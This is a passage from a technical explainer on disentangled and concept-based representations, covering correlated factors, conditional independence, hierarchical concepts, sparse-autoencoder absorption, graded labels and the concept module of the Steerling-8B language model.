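| Labels and independence | 69.8% | 65.0% | 1.07 × foot − 0.46 × height |
| Labels and conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% | foot measurement only |

The model trained only on labels uses measured height to correct for noise in measured foot length. This is the best possible strategy on the training data, but it makes the foot length unit respond to height, so the unit becomes less accurate once the correlation disappears.

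Forcing the two units to be independent does even more damage. Funke and colleagues proved that if two factors share information, independent units can't both contain everything about their own factors:

$$I(s_1;s_2)>0 \text{ and } I(z_1;z_2)=0 \;\Rightarrow\; I(z_k;s_k)<H(s_k)\text{ for at least one }k.$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the true factors, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the units. If one unit fully determined foot length and another fully determined height, the two units would share at least as much information as foot length and height do.

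Funke and colleagues therefore proposed that the units be independent only once a true label is known:

$$I(z_1;z_2\,|\,s_1)=0\quad\text{and}\quad I(z_1;z_2\,|\,s_2)=0.$$

Among people of the same height, the height unit's value should not help predict the foot length unit's value. Across people of all heights, the two units may correlate as strongly as the concepts do. Interconcept leakage scores similarly subtract the overlap between the true labels. Requiring this independence at a fixed height also rules out the pair $F$ and $E$, because longer feet then mean a lower $E$.

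One method groups the examples in a batch by their label for one concept and shuffles the other units' values among the examples in each group. It then penalises dependence with a discriminator, as FactorVAE does. FactorVAE, however, shuffles codes across the whole batch, which pushes the units towards full independence.

One test of this method used celebrity photos chosen so that most men were smiling and most women weren't, with a correlation of 0.8. A classifier trained only on labels failed to recognise the rare unsmiling men in 49% of cases, compared with 25% for one trained for conditional independence. The shuffling needs labels with discrete values, so a continuous measurement such as height would first have to be divided into ranges.

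### Other replacements for independence

Conditional independence requires labels. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, proposed a weaker requirement that doesn't. Their example is a set of photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. A cow on sand is unlikely but possible, so they require only that every combination of values can occur, however rarely. In other words, the support of the distribution, which is the set of values with non-zero probability, must factorise:

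$$\mathcal S(p(z))=\mathcal S(p(z_1))\times\dots\times\mathcal S(p(z_k)).$$

*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) had reached the same criterion from a causal definition of disentanglement.

To encourage this, Roth and colleagues take two latent variables at a time and form every combination of the values they take in a batch. They measure how far each combination is from the nearest real code and penalise the largest distance. If a batch contains only the codes (0, 0) and (1, 1), the new combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0) are each 1 away from the nearest real code, so the penalty is 1. Adding one real example of each new combination to the batch would reduce the penalty to zero.

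The table gives median DCI disentanglement, measured on uncorrelated pictures, for a β-VAE with and without this penalty.

| Correlations in training | 3D Shapes, β-VAE | 3D Shapes, with penalty | dSprites, β-VAE | dSprites, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| One pair | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Two pairs | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| One factor with all others | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

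The penalty helped in every case, but scores still fell as more factors became correlated, and they stayed very low on dSprites. The criterion also can't identify the right variables by itself. Variables that follow a bell curve have no limits, so every combination of $F$ and $E$ is possible, just as every combination of $F$ and $H$ is. Real feet and heights do have limits, but the assumption that every combination is possible then looks doubtful, since very tall people don't have toddler-sized feet. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their method still relies on the networks' inductive biases.

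Almudévar and Ortega offer a definition for judging a finished code instead. They call a latent variable $z$ minimal for a factor $y$ if it contains information only about that factor, and sufficient if it contains everything the input $x$ reveals about it. Their scores for the two properties are

$$m=\frac{I(z;y)}{I(z;x)},\qquad s=\frac{I(z;y)}{I(y;x)}.$$

A variable that equals height scores 1 on both sufficiency and minimality. It contains some information about foot length, but all of that comes through height, so the variable is still minimal. $E$ isn't sufficient, because its correlation with height is only 0.6, and it isn't minimal, because you can still work out foot length from it when you already know height.

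Older scores can penalise a perfect code. Suppose foot length and height, sorted into bins, each have an entropy of 1.5 nats and share 0.5 nats of information. A code with one perfect coordinate for each would have a mutual information gap of only (1.5 − 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.67, because the score subtracts the 0.5 nats that the height coordinate carries about foot length. In tests on hand-built codes, Almudévar and Ortega found that the new scores stayed at 1 for perfect codes no matter how dependent the factors were, while the mutual information gap and several other scores did not.

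They also compared the scores across networks trained on dSprites, MPI3D and 3D Shapes. As the factors became more dependent on each other, only sufficiency continued to track how accurately a classifier could predict a factor from a single latent variable. This is reassuring but not very surprising, since sufficiency measures nearly the same thing. Computing the new scores requires labels, and the scores can't be used directly as a training objective because they sort values into bins.

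### Separate causes and separate mechanisms

A different approach asks what would happen if someone changed one factor. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, allow factors to share a cause as long as they don't affect each other. In their example, a robot handles objects from 3D printers that can make certain shapes only in some colours. Shape and colour are then correlated, but repainting an object wouldn't change its shape. In symbols,

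$$p\big(g_i\,|\,\mathrm{do}(g_j)\big)=p(g_i),$$

where $\mathrm{do}(g_j)$ means setting factor $g_j$ from outside rather than just observing it.

One way to test a code is to hold one factor fixed, change the others, and measure how far the latent variable for the fixed factor moves. If someone's feet grew by one standard deviation while their height stayed the same, a height variable wouldn't move, but $E$ would drop by 1.33.

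Suter and colleagues' definition doesn't cover factors that cause each other. Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms*, use the example of a lamp, a pendulum and the pendulum's shadow. Moving the lamp or the pendulum has to move the shadow, so a model that kept the shadow still would be wrong. What should stay separate are the mechanisms, meaning the rules by which each variable depends on its causes. Their model writes each variable as

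$$z_i=f_i(\epsilon_i,\,z_{\mathrm{pa}_i}),$$

where $z_{\mathrm{pa}_i}$ are its direct causes and $\epsilon_i$ is independent noise.

This gets around Proposition 1 by separating the independent variables from the named ones. The earlier equation $H=0.8F+0.6E$ has the same form, with $E$ as the noise. A model can keep $F$ and $E$ independent internally and still output foot length and height as correlated, named variables. But the equation $F=0.8H+0.6E'$, with a different noise term, fits the bell-curve data equally well, so the data can't show whether foot length affects height or height affects foot length. Komanduri and colleagues supply the causal graph in advance and label the variables.

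*Mechanistic Independence* avoids both requirements by defining factors through their effects on the picture, regardless of how often their values occur together. In the strictest version, each pixel may depend on at most one factor. A looser version lets the sets of affected pixels overlap, as when one object casts a shadow on another, provided that neither set contains the other. Under further conditions, each version identifies the factors even when they are correlated. But many named concepts don't divide the pixels this way. For example, changing an object's colour affects its whole surface, including most of the pixels that change when it rotates.

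None of these criteria helps if one factor completely determines another, as temperature determines resistance in the circuit that Joshi and colleagues describe. Similarly, if everyone's feet were exactly 15% of their height, foot length and height would be a single factor.

### The price of independence

In *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (August 2026), Łazęcka and Szczurek prove how different constraints limit the match between latent variables and labelled concepts. They consider every linear transformation of a code that gives each variable a variance of 1. They measure alignment as the sum of the correlations between each variable and its own concept, and find the transformation with the best alignment under each constraint.

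Their theorem ranks constraints on the latent variables by how much alignment they allow. Alignment is highest with no constraint. It is lower, or at best equal, if the variables must be uncorrelated, which for bell curves means independent. Compromises between these two cases give intermediate alignment. Alignment is lowest if each variable may correlate only with its own concept.

Applying their formulas to a code that already contains foot length and height exactly gives the following values. The compromise gives equal weight to alignment and to staying close to the independent solution.

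| Constraint | Variable for foot length | Correlation with foot length | Correlation between the two variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $F$ | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Compromise | $1.28F-0.38H$ | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Independent variables | $1.49F-0.75H$ | 0.89 | 0 |
| Exclusive dependence | $1.67F-1.33H$ | 0.60 | −0.80 |

Exclusive dependence gives the worst match, even though it sounds like the ideal of one variable per concept. The foot length variable has to become "foot length beyond what height predicts" to be uncorrelated with height. The two variables then also have a strong negative correlation with each other. In this example, the constraints worsen the match unless the concepts are uncorrelated.

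Łazęcka and Szczurek found the same order when they applied the transformations to image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and a standard vision transformer, using 20 kinds of animal as the concepts. Disentanglement scores ranked the versions differently. In simulations, the DCI scores generally improved as the independence constraint was relaxed, while SAP, which measures the gap between how well the best and second-best variables predict a concept, was better with independence. Someone who picks a model by its score may therefore be choosing a definition of disentanglement without realising it.

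The theorem covers only linear transformations and measures dependence by correlation. Funke and colleagues' result is more general because it covers any kind of dependence, but it shows only that some information must be lost, not how much.

### Which correlations should a model keep?

Accurate variables for height and foot length will correlate in any ordinary group of people, so removing the correlation makes at least one of them inaccurate. But using a person's feet as evidence for their height leads to mistakes about tall people with small feet. A model should usually let these two values correlate but compute each from its own evidence.

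For other concepts, the connection is part of the meaning. Body mass index is weight divided by the square of height, so a variable that ignored weight wouldn't be body mass index. A dark patch that stayed still when the lamp moved wouldn't be a shadow. One useful test is whether people would still use the word the same way if the correlation no longer held. A tall person with tiny feet is still tall, and an unsmiling man is still a man, so those correlations shouldn't affect how the model recognises height or gender.

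Träuble and colleagues give three reasons for removing such dependence from a representation. The correlation may differ in the next data set, for example if the training data covered only one sex or age group. People may want to change one property and see what follows. And in decisions about people, a variable for a legitimate property should not substitute for a protected one, such as race or sex. The models in their study became more unfair by a standard measure as the correlation grew stronger.

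Correlations can also be useful. An investigator who has only a footprint can use its length to guess the person's height. But treating that guess as a measurement would be a mistake, because correcting the foot length would then change the recorded height of someone whose height was already known.

Funke and colleagues acknowledge that someone must decide in advance which correlations their method should ignore. They suggest that future methods could compare several data sets and look for correlations that change between them. That would probably reveal correlations caused by the limits of a particular 3D printer, since another printer wouldn't share those limits. It would help less with foot length and height, which are correlated in practically every population even though people regard them as separate concepts.

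## What happens when concepts are nested or have no sharp boundary?

A tall person can have small feet, but every dog is an animal by definition, so no new data set will break that connection. If a model treats the two concepts as independent, with "animal" in 30% of pictures and "dog" in 10%, it implies that 7% of pictures show a dog that isn't an animal. Roth and colleagues proposed the weaker requirement that every combination of values be possible, but that fails here too, because "dog" without "animal" is impossible.

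"Beak length" has no value for a dog. A flat list of coordinates must still hold a number for it, and a zero would look like a very short beak.

### Variables that apply only to some things

In *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2021) designed codes whose variables can switch on and off. They compare such a code to a settings screen where choosing an option reveals sliders specific to it. In their image dataset Spaceshapes, every object has a position and a shape. Moons also have a phase, stars have a sharpness, and ships have an angle. Only ships with a jet have a jet length.

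Their method learns the tree of variables from unlabelled data. It first compresses the data with an ordinary autoencoder and measures, around each point, the directions in which neighbouring points vary. Ships with jets vary in one more direction than the other shapes. The method groups points that vary in similar directions, and links each group to a higher-dimensional group that encloses it. It then trains a second autoencoder that masks the variables that don't apply to a picture. Like FactorVAE, it discourages dependence between variables by shuffling their values between pictures, but it shuffles each variable only among pictures where that variable is active.

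The method found the right tree on eight of nine data sets and disentangled the variables almost perfectly on six. The test was narrow, since eight of the nine sets came from variants of one artificial process that cuts and shifts line segments. On one of these eight, Ross and Doshi-Velez gave the model the true tree and compared the two kinds of shuffling. FactorVAE's shuffling didn't seem to help, while shuffling among active values brought the model close to a fully supervised one.

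Even when the tree is correct, its variables can be defined in more than one way. A single variable could control the phase of moons, the sharpness of stars and the angle of ships, and the model would produce the same pictures as it would with three separate variables. Under Ross and Doshi-Velez's main score, the two solutions are equivalent. But the shared variable is worse for naming, because its name has to change with the shape.

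### Bottlenecks with concept trees

If a person switches off "animal" in a flat concept bottleneck, "dog" stays on. Such contradictions also arise without any intervention. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) measured how often the general concept, such as "building", was active when a specific one, such as "school", was. On photographs of scenes, the share for LF-CBM was 0.63 at the loosest threshold for calling a concept active and 0.08 at the strictest.

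Their alternative puts concepts and pictures in hyperbolic space, a curved space where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches grows in a tree. Each concept has a cone, and general concepts lie near the centre and have wide cones. A picture activates a concept by the amount

$$a=\max\left(0,\ \eta-\frac{\phi}{\omega}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is the picture's angle from the cone's axis, $\omega$ is the cone's half-width and $\eta$ sets the strictness. With $\eta=1.5$, a picture 20° from the axis of a cone with a half-width of 40° gets an activation of 1. If the half-width is 10°, it gets 0.

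This raised the share to 0.84 at the loosest threshold and 0.17 at the strictest. Even at the loosest threshold, then, 16% of the active specific concepts were active without their parent, although Uyterlinde and colleagues call the activations hierarchically consistent "by construction". The cones are more clearly useful for corrections, because switching off a concept also switches off everything the model places inside its cone. They help less with birds, where useful concepts such as "spotted wing" have no obvious parent.

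In *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) build a tree of concepts into a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector. They start with coarse labels, such as "contains vegetables", and use a sparse autoencoder to look for finer concepts, such as "contains onions", in each coarse concept's vectors. They then train a new model with the finer concepts placed under the coarse ones.

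In one study, 20 participants accepted 68% of the automatically named sub-concepts as examples of the parent concept or as the same thing, compared with 4% for random words. They agreed that a picture showed the named sub-concept in 55% of cases, compared with 1% for random pictures. On five data sets with known sub-concepts, the discovered sub-concepts had an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.93. That average is somewhat inflated because Hill and colleagues left out discovered sub-concepts that didn't match a known one reasonably well.

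When a person marks "onions" as present, the model also turns on "vegetables", as it should. But it sets the other sub-concepts to zero, which suits kinds of bird better than a dish with onions and carrots. The tree doesn't rule out contradictory probabilities either. The model computes the parent's probability as

$$\hat p=\tfrac12\left(\hat p^{+}+1-\hat p^{-}\right),$$

where $\hat p^{+}$ belongs to the likeliest sub-concept that implies the parent, and $\hat p^{-}$ to the likeliest one that excludes it. If these are 0.9 for onions and 0.3 for something found only in dishes without vegetables, "vegetables" gets 0.8. The model then considers onions more likely than vegetables.

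*Digging Deeper* (2026) extends this design to trees of any depth. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) instead uses a tree as a series of decisions that narrow down the answer. Each decision has its own concepts, so a prediction relies mainly on the concepts along one path.

### The geometry of categories in language models

Nobody gives a language model a concept tree, but its internal vectors may reflect one anyway. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the vectors that a model uses to score each possible next token. They reasoned that changing "mammal" to "bird" should change the kind of animal without affecting whether the text is about an animal. From a definition of concept vectors based on this idea, they derived

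$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot\left(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}\right)=0.$$

The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a vector at right angles to it. If "animal" is (3, 0, 0), "mammal" could be (3, 2, 0) and "bird" could be (3, −1, 2). The vectors for alternative kinds form the corners of a solid shape, which for mammal, bird, reptile and fish is a tetrahedron. Park and colleagues reported these patterns in Gemma and LLaMA-3 for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind.

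Critics objected that the patterns appear almost everywhere. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis with categories made of random words and again found right angles and tetrahedra. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine of typically about 0.02. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found the same patterns even in random, untrained vectors, once they were whitened as in the original analysis.

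One of the original paper's authors answered with better controls. Pairing concepts with the wrong parents did not produce right angles, so the number of dimensions can't fully explain them. Shuffling the vectors among the words did produce right angles, but only when the words used to estimate "mammal" were also used to estimate "animal". When the two estimates used separate words, only the real vectors still showed right angles. This answers the objection about hierarchy well, but it doesn't make the tetrahedra more informative.

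Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose that hierarchical geometry arises because words close together in WordNet's tree also tend to appear near each other in text. In their fitted curve, a measure of this association falls from 0.57 for words one step apart to 0.17 at two steps and 0.01 at four. They proved that such a decline makes the main directions of variation separate broad branches first, such as plants and animals, and finer ones later. They found this order in Gemma and in word2vec, a much simpler method based on word co-occurrence. Vectors computed from the curve alone also had nearly right angles between parents and refinements, so finding those angles in a language model doesn't show that it has a special mechanism for hierarchy.

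In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use such information, working with the intermediate layers of four models. For each level of a hierarchy, they fitted a linear map from a child, such as "Osaka", to its parent, "Japan". Depending on the model and subject, the resulting vectors identified the right parent in 53% to 98% of cases. Swapping one parent's vector for another's made the model favour the new parent in 12% to 75% of cases. The models therefore depend on these vectors to some extent, but the parents the vectors identify can be inconsistent. In one example, the vectors correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans but then placed them among the fish.

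### When the specific unit takes over

When a general concept and a specific one have separate units, the specific unit can respond in place of the general one in some cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this in sparse autoencoders, which are trained to keep few units active. In one autoencoder, a unit responded to most words starting with S but not to "short". A separate unit for "short" responded instead and also carried the information about the first letter. When the researchers removed the first-letter part of its direction, that unit no longer had a significant effect on the language model's answer about the first letter.

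Absorption happens because training rewards sparsity. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $h$ the direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Two separate units represent the word as $s+h$ with an activation of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single unit with the direction $(s+h)/\sqrt2$ needs an activation of only 1.41. Both reconstruct the word perfectly, so a penalty on total activation favours the single unit. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on language models, including hundreds of publicly released ones.

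The result is a general unit that doesn't respond to everything its name covers. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a unit for female names that doesn't respond to "Lily" because another unit specialises in that name. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, also describe a gradual form, in which a stronger response from the "tennis racket" unit weakens the response of the "tennis" unit without eliminating it. They found that both forms damaged the hierarchies in autoencoders trained on images.

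Complete labels discourage absorption, since an "animal" unit that doesn't respond to dogs will be wrong on every dog picture labelled "animal". But people don't give complete labels unprompted. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976), Eleanor Rosch and colleagues found that people usually name things at a middle level of generality, such as "chair" rather than "furniture" or "kitchen chair". If missing tags count as "no", a "furniture" unit trained on the data may learn to respond to all furniture except chairs.

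### Typical, atypical and borderline cases

Rosch is better known for prototype theory, which holds that people judge whether something belongs to a category by its similarity to typical members. The older view was that a category is defined by a list of conditions that all its members meet. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), she asked people to rate examples from 1 (very good) to 7 (very poor). As examples of birds, robins scored 1.02, penguins 4.53 and bats 6.15.

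Penguins are unusual birds, but they are still birds, so a low typicality rating doesn't justify labeling them 0.4 for "bird". *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) shows that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though the same people agree that a number is either odd or not. A unit that gives penguins 0.4 may be tracking typicality, which is a different concept from "bird".

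Category membership is unsettled in borderline cases. McCloskey and Glucksberg, in *Natural Categories: Well Defined or Fuzzy Sets?* (1978), asked people whether various items belonged to a category and repeated the questions about a month later. People gave stable answers about clear members and clear non-members, but they often disagreed with each other about the items in between, and many changed their answers the second time.

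Philosophers discuss concepts with no sharp boundary through the sorites paradox. A man of 150 cm isn't tall and a man of 200 cm is, yet no single millimetre between them seems to make the difference. Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy sets (1965) allow "tall" to be true to a degree. Kit Fine (1975) counted a statement as true only if it holds for every acceptable place to draw the line. Timothy Williamson (1994) argued that there is a sharp line but nobody can know where it is.

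The choice between Zadeh's rule and Fine's account affects how a model should combine concepts. Suppose a patch of colour is halfway between red and orange, and the units for red and orange each output 0.5. Zadeh's rule gives "the patch is red and orange" the lower of the two values, which is also 0.5. On Fine's account the statement is false, because no acceptable line between the colours puts the patch on both sides.

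### What a 0/1 label does to a graded concept

Suppose ten people look at a photograph of a bird and six of them call its chest striped. A majority vote gives the bird a label of 1, just as if all ten had agreed. The loss that Locatello and colleagues used in their few-label study is lowest when a unit's output equals the label. With the majority label, an output of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51 and an output of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, so training pushes the unit towards certainty. With a soft label of 0.6, the share of people who said "striped", those losses are 0.67 and 1.85, so training pushes the unit towards 0.6.

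The vote loses more information here than the 0/1 format does. If one randomly chosen person labelled each picture, about 60% of similar birds would get a 1, and a unit trained on enough of them would learn to output about 0.6. Shani (2026) raises a related worry in *From Found to Designed*, that a language model may lose distinctions it would otherwise have learned if designers fix concepts too early in domains without clear definitions.

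Soft labels, which record the proportion of people who gave each answer, can also improve accuracy. In *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected about 50 judgements for each of 10,000 small photographs. Networks trained on soft labels did better on new data sets than networks trained on single labels, and were more robust to pictures deliberately altered to cause errors. The labels named whole objects, such as "cat" or "ship", and concepts like "striped" probably have more borderline cases.

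People who correct a model can be unsure too. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), Collins, Barker and colleagues pointed out that earlier tests of concept interventions had usually assumed a person who is always certain and correct. They collected graded judgements of bird attributes and found that training on uncertain labels may help models handle uncertain corrections.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, based on the sparrow model from Bogani and colleagues' study, "striped chest" had a weight of 1.2 and a value between −1 and 1, and the other five concepts contributed 0.52 to the total. If a birdwatcher is 60% sure of the stripes, one option is to enter the corresponding point on the scale, 0.2, which gives a 68% probability of a Savannah sparrow. Another is to average the probabilities with stripes (85%) and without them (34%), weighted by the birdwatcher's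 confidence, which gives 64%. With a weight of 5 instead of 1.2, the two methods would give 82% and 60%. Averaging is right if the bird has either clear stripes or none, while the intermediate value makes more sense if the stripes are faint and the model learned from graded labels.

Probabilistic concept units are meant to express uncertainty more fully. Sinha and Zhang mention Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models (Kim et al., 2023), which treat each concept as a draw from a probability distribution. A wide distribution marks an uncertain concept, but we can't tell from the width alone whether the photograph is blurred or the stripes are faint.

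### Three meanings of 0.6

Suppose a model reads knee X-rays, and its unit for "narrowed joint space" outputs 0.6 for three patients.

Anna's X-ray is blurred. Her joint is either clearly narrowed or clearly normal, and the model gives narrowing a probability of 0.6. It makes sense to take another X-ray. Suppose treating a normal knee has a loss of 1, leaving a narrowed one untreated has a loss of 3, and taking a new X-ray has a loss of 0.1. Treating Anna now has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and not treating her has an expected loss of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If a new X-ray settles the question, the loss is only 0.1.

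Ben's X-ray is clear and shows a gap of 3.5 mm. Six of ten radiologists call this narrowed because they use a cutoff of 4 mm, while the other four use 3 mm. A new X-ray would show the same gap, and asking more radiologists would only measure the disagreement more precisely. The clinic has to decide which cutoff its model should use. Ben's value for "narrowed" is then 1 if the cutoff is 4 mm and 0 if it is 3 mm.

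Carla's X-ray is also sharp, and her radiologists, who share a graded standard, all place her joint a little past the middle of the scale from normal to severely narrowed. Here 0.6 is the degree of narrowing, so the model should pass it on unchanged, and might then recommend a milder treatment. If the only choice is to treat or not, someone has to set a cut-off by weighing the consequences. Williamson would say that Carla's joint is either narrowed or not, but since no X-ray could reveal which, the clinic should still act the same way.

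A data set has to keep more than the average rating to tell these patients apart. The variance distinguishes Ben, whose ratings are six 1s and four 0s (variance 0.24), from Carla, whose ratings are all close to 0.6 (variance near zero). But Anna's radiologists might all write 0.6 as well, meaning a 60% chance, so the form needs separate questions about how narrow the joint looks and how sure they are.

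## Can a large language model be trained around named concepts?

Radiologists could fill in such a form for a few thousand knees, but a large language model learns from a trillion or more tokens, far too many for people to label. Language models built around named concepts therefore take most of their labels from other models. They also need a much longer list of concepts. A hundred or so attributes can describe a bird, but a language model has to write about tax law, recipes and broken code.

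### Bottlenecks and labelled features for text

Early concept bottlenecks for language only classified texts. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes one, the Text Bottleneck Model, in which GPT-4 labels the concepts in each text and a linear predictor predicts the class from those labels. The paper extended bottlenecks to models that write text. Its concepts came from ChatGPT and suited particular data sets, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out. For news articles, they were categories such as sport, business and technology.

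The 2024 model also has an unlabelled pathway for everything its concepts leave out. According to Gao and colleagues, adversarial training keeps the named concepts out of this pathway. Typically, a second network learns to predict the concepts from the pathway, and the model learns to make those predictions fail. However, *The Illusion of Control* (2026) reports that control over concept-bottleneck text generation can fail without any visible sign when it relies on inverting a classifier, which means working backwards from a desired concept to an internal state.

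Another option is to attach named features to a finished model. *AlignSAE* (2025) first trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on a model's internal states, then trains it further so that each of six relations gets its own feature. To measure how widely a concept spreads over features, it takes the share $B_{c,k}$ of concept $c$'s average activation that falls on feature $k$, and computes

$$\mathrm{EffFeat}(c)=\exp\Big(-\sum_k B_{c,k}\log B_{c,k}\Big).$$

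A concept that activates one feature scores 1, and one that activates two features equally scores 2. Ordinary autoencoders scored in the hundreds or thousands. But the comparison is skewed in AlignSAE's favor. The formula as defined covers only the six reserved features, so AlignSAE can't score above 6, even if a concept also activates many unreserved features.

*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) fixes the pattern of active concepts in advance and can train the decoder alone, so it doesn't need the usual penalty that keeps most features at zero. Neither method changes how the language model works, so a well-named feature may still describe something the model doesn't use.

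Shani describes other ways to introduce concepts. For instance, a training objective can give several wordings of one idea the same target, or a program can guide generation with a graph of known relations. Changing the objective is relatively easy but leaves the network opaque, while changing the architecture makes concepts directly editable but requires a more invasive redesign. No shared benchmark compares these approaches.

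Concepts can also be learned first and named later. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder to compress the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at each token into 16 active concepts out of 32,768. A second model had to predict the next stretch of text from those concepts, and an automated system then described each concept from the texts that activated it most. When the conversation implied that the user was male, the active concepts included one described as the name "Jeff" and another as the name "Luis". These helped the second model answer questions about gender, but someone searching the descriptions for "male user" would miss them.

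### Steerling-8B and its labels

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from Guide Labs, has almost the same number of named concepts, 33,732, but the names existed before the model did. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), presented it as the first interpretable model that can trace each token to the input, to understandable concepts and to training data. The full technical account, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, followed in August.

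Most language models predict the next token from the ones before it. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill each block in any order. Guide Labs chose this design partly because concepts usually span phrases rather than single tokens.

The labels come from a system called Atlas. Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic writing, mathematics and code, into 44 million chunks of whole sentences. A typical chunk has about 150 tokens of web text or 256 tokens of mathematics or code. Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, tagged each chunk with short phrases describing features such as its topic, purpose and tone. For example, it tagged a chunk about finding rare creatures in a Pokémon game with "gaming", "shiny-mechanics" and "how-to". This produced about 500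 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct.

Many of these tags meant nearly the same thing. Atlas converted each distinct tag into a list of 768 numbers that reflects its meaning, then sorted the lists into 80,000 clusters, grouping tags such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". Mistral Small scored the clusters for coherence, and Guide Labs discarded about 17,000. Mistral Small then wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. Guide Labs added short lists of concepts for tone, demographic references and topics relevant to AI alignment.

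Guide Labs trained a much smaller annotator on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks, then ran it on about 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens, to label the whole training corpus.

Guide Labs checked the labels by having Mistral Small rate how clearly each one applied to its chunk, where 5 means the concept is central and 3 means it is moderately present. The original tags averaged 3.62, and the concepts derived from them averaged 3.50. The annotator's predictions on new chunks averaged only 2.94, and Steerling-8B learned from this kind of label. Guide Labs counted any rating of 2 or more as a success, which is lenient because a 2 means the connection is weak or tangential.

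Mistral Small also judged tags and names it had produced itself. People who rated small samples gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the model did, which is reassuring, but the samples for tags and concepts had only 50 chunks each.

### What the human raters judged

A language model can invent a fluent name for a meaningless cluster, so Guide Labs also tested the names on people. For each concept $c$, it listed the words $w$ with the highest lift,

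$$\mathrm{lift}(w,c)=\frac{P(w|c)}{P(w)}.$$

If "appellate" makes up 0.2% of the words in chunks with a certain label and 0.01% of all words, its lift is 20.

Nine people saw only these word lists for 100 concepts from different subject areas. They wrote a name for each list and rated how clearly the words formed a concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and an incoherent list in 17%. In the next stage, eight people rated how well several possible names fitted 34 of the same lists, without knowing where the names came from.

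| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 3.98 | 205 |
| Another participant | 3.50 | 402 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 | 205 |
| A nearby concept in a subject catalogue | 2.08 | 205 |

The raters clearly preferred the real names to the distractors, so they weren't just approving any plausible name. They also preferred Mistral Small's names to the human ones, but the comparison favored Mistral Small, which named each cluster using 50 to 100 of its tags, while the participants saw only the word list.

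The study is good evidence that Atlas can name a group of related words. But it covered one name in a thousand, and Guide Labs acknowledges that the results don't certify each concept in the library. The study also didn't test whether a unit in Steerling-8B follows a given concept, or whether the annotator gives the concept to the right chunks, so a concept with an excellent name could still have poor labels.

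### From hidden state to output

For each token position, Steerling-8B's main network computes a hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model passes $h$ to a linear output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

Steerling-8B has a concept module between the two. One small network, $f$, computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each of the 33,732 named concepts, and another, $g$, does the same for 101,196 unlabelled units, which form the unknown channel:

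$$k=\sigma(f(h)),\qquad u=\sigma(g(h)).$$

Every named concept also has a learned vector $K_i$, and every unlabelled unit a vector $U_j$. The module multiplies the vectors by their activations and adds them up. It then adds a residual, $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat k=\sum_i k_iK_i,\qquad \hat u=\sum_j u_jU_j,\qquad \varepsilon=h-\hat k-\hat u,$$

$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon.$$

The output layer receives $\bar h$. Since this layer is linear, the logit for a token $y$ with output weights $W_y$ is an exact sum of contributions:

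$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)+\sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y)+\varepsilon\cdot W_y.$$

In the finished model, at most 32 named concepts and 128 unlabelled units contribute at each position. The following invented example shows how the logit for "verdict" might add up in a sentence about a jury.

| Part | Activation | Effect at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trials | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
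| Tax law | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
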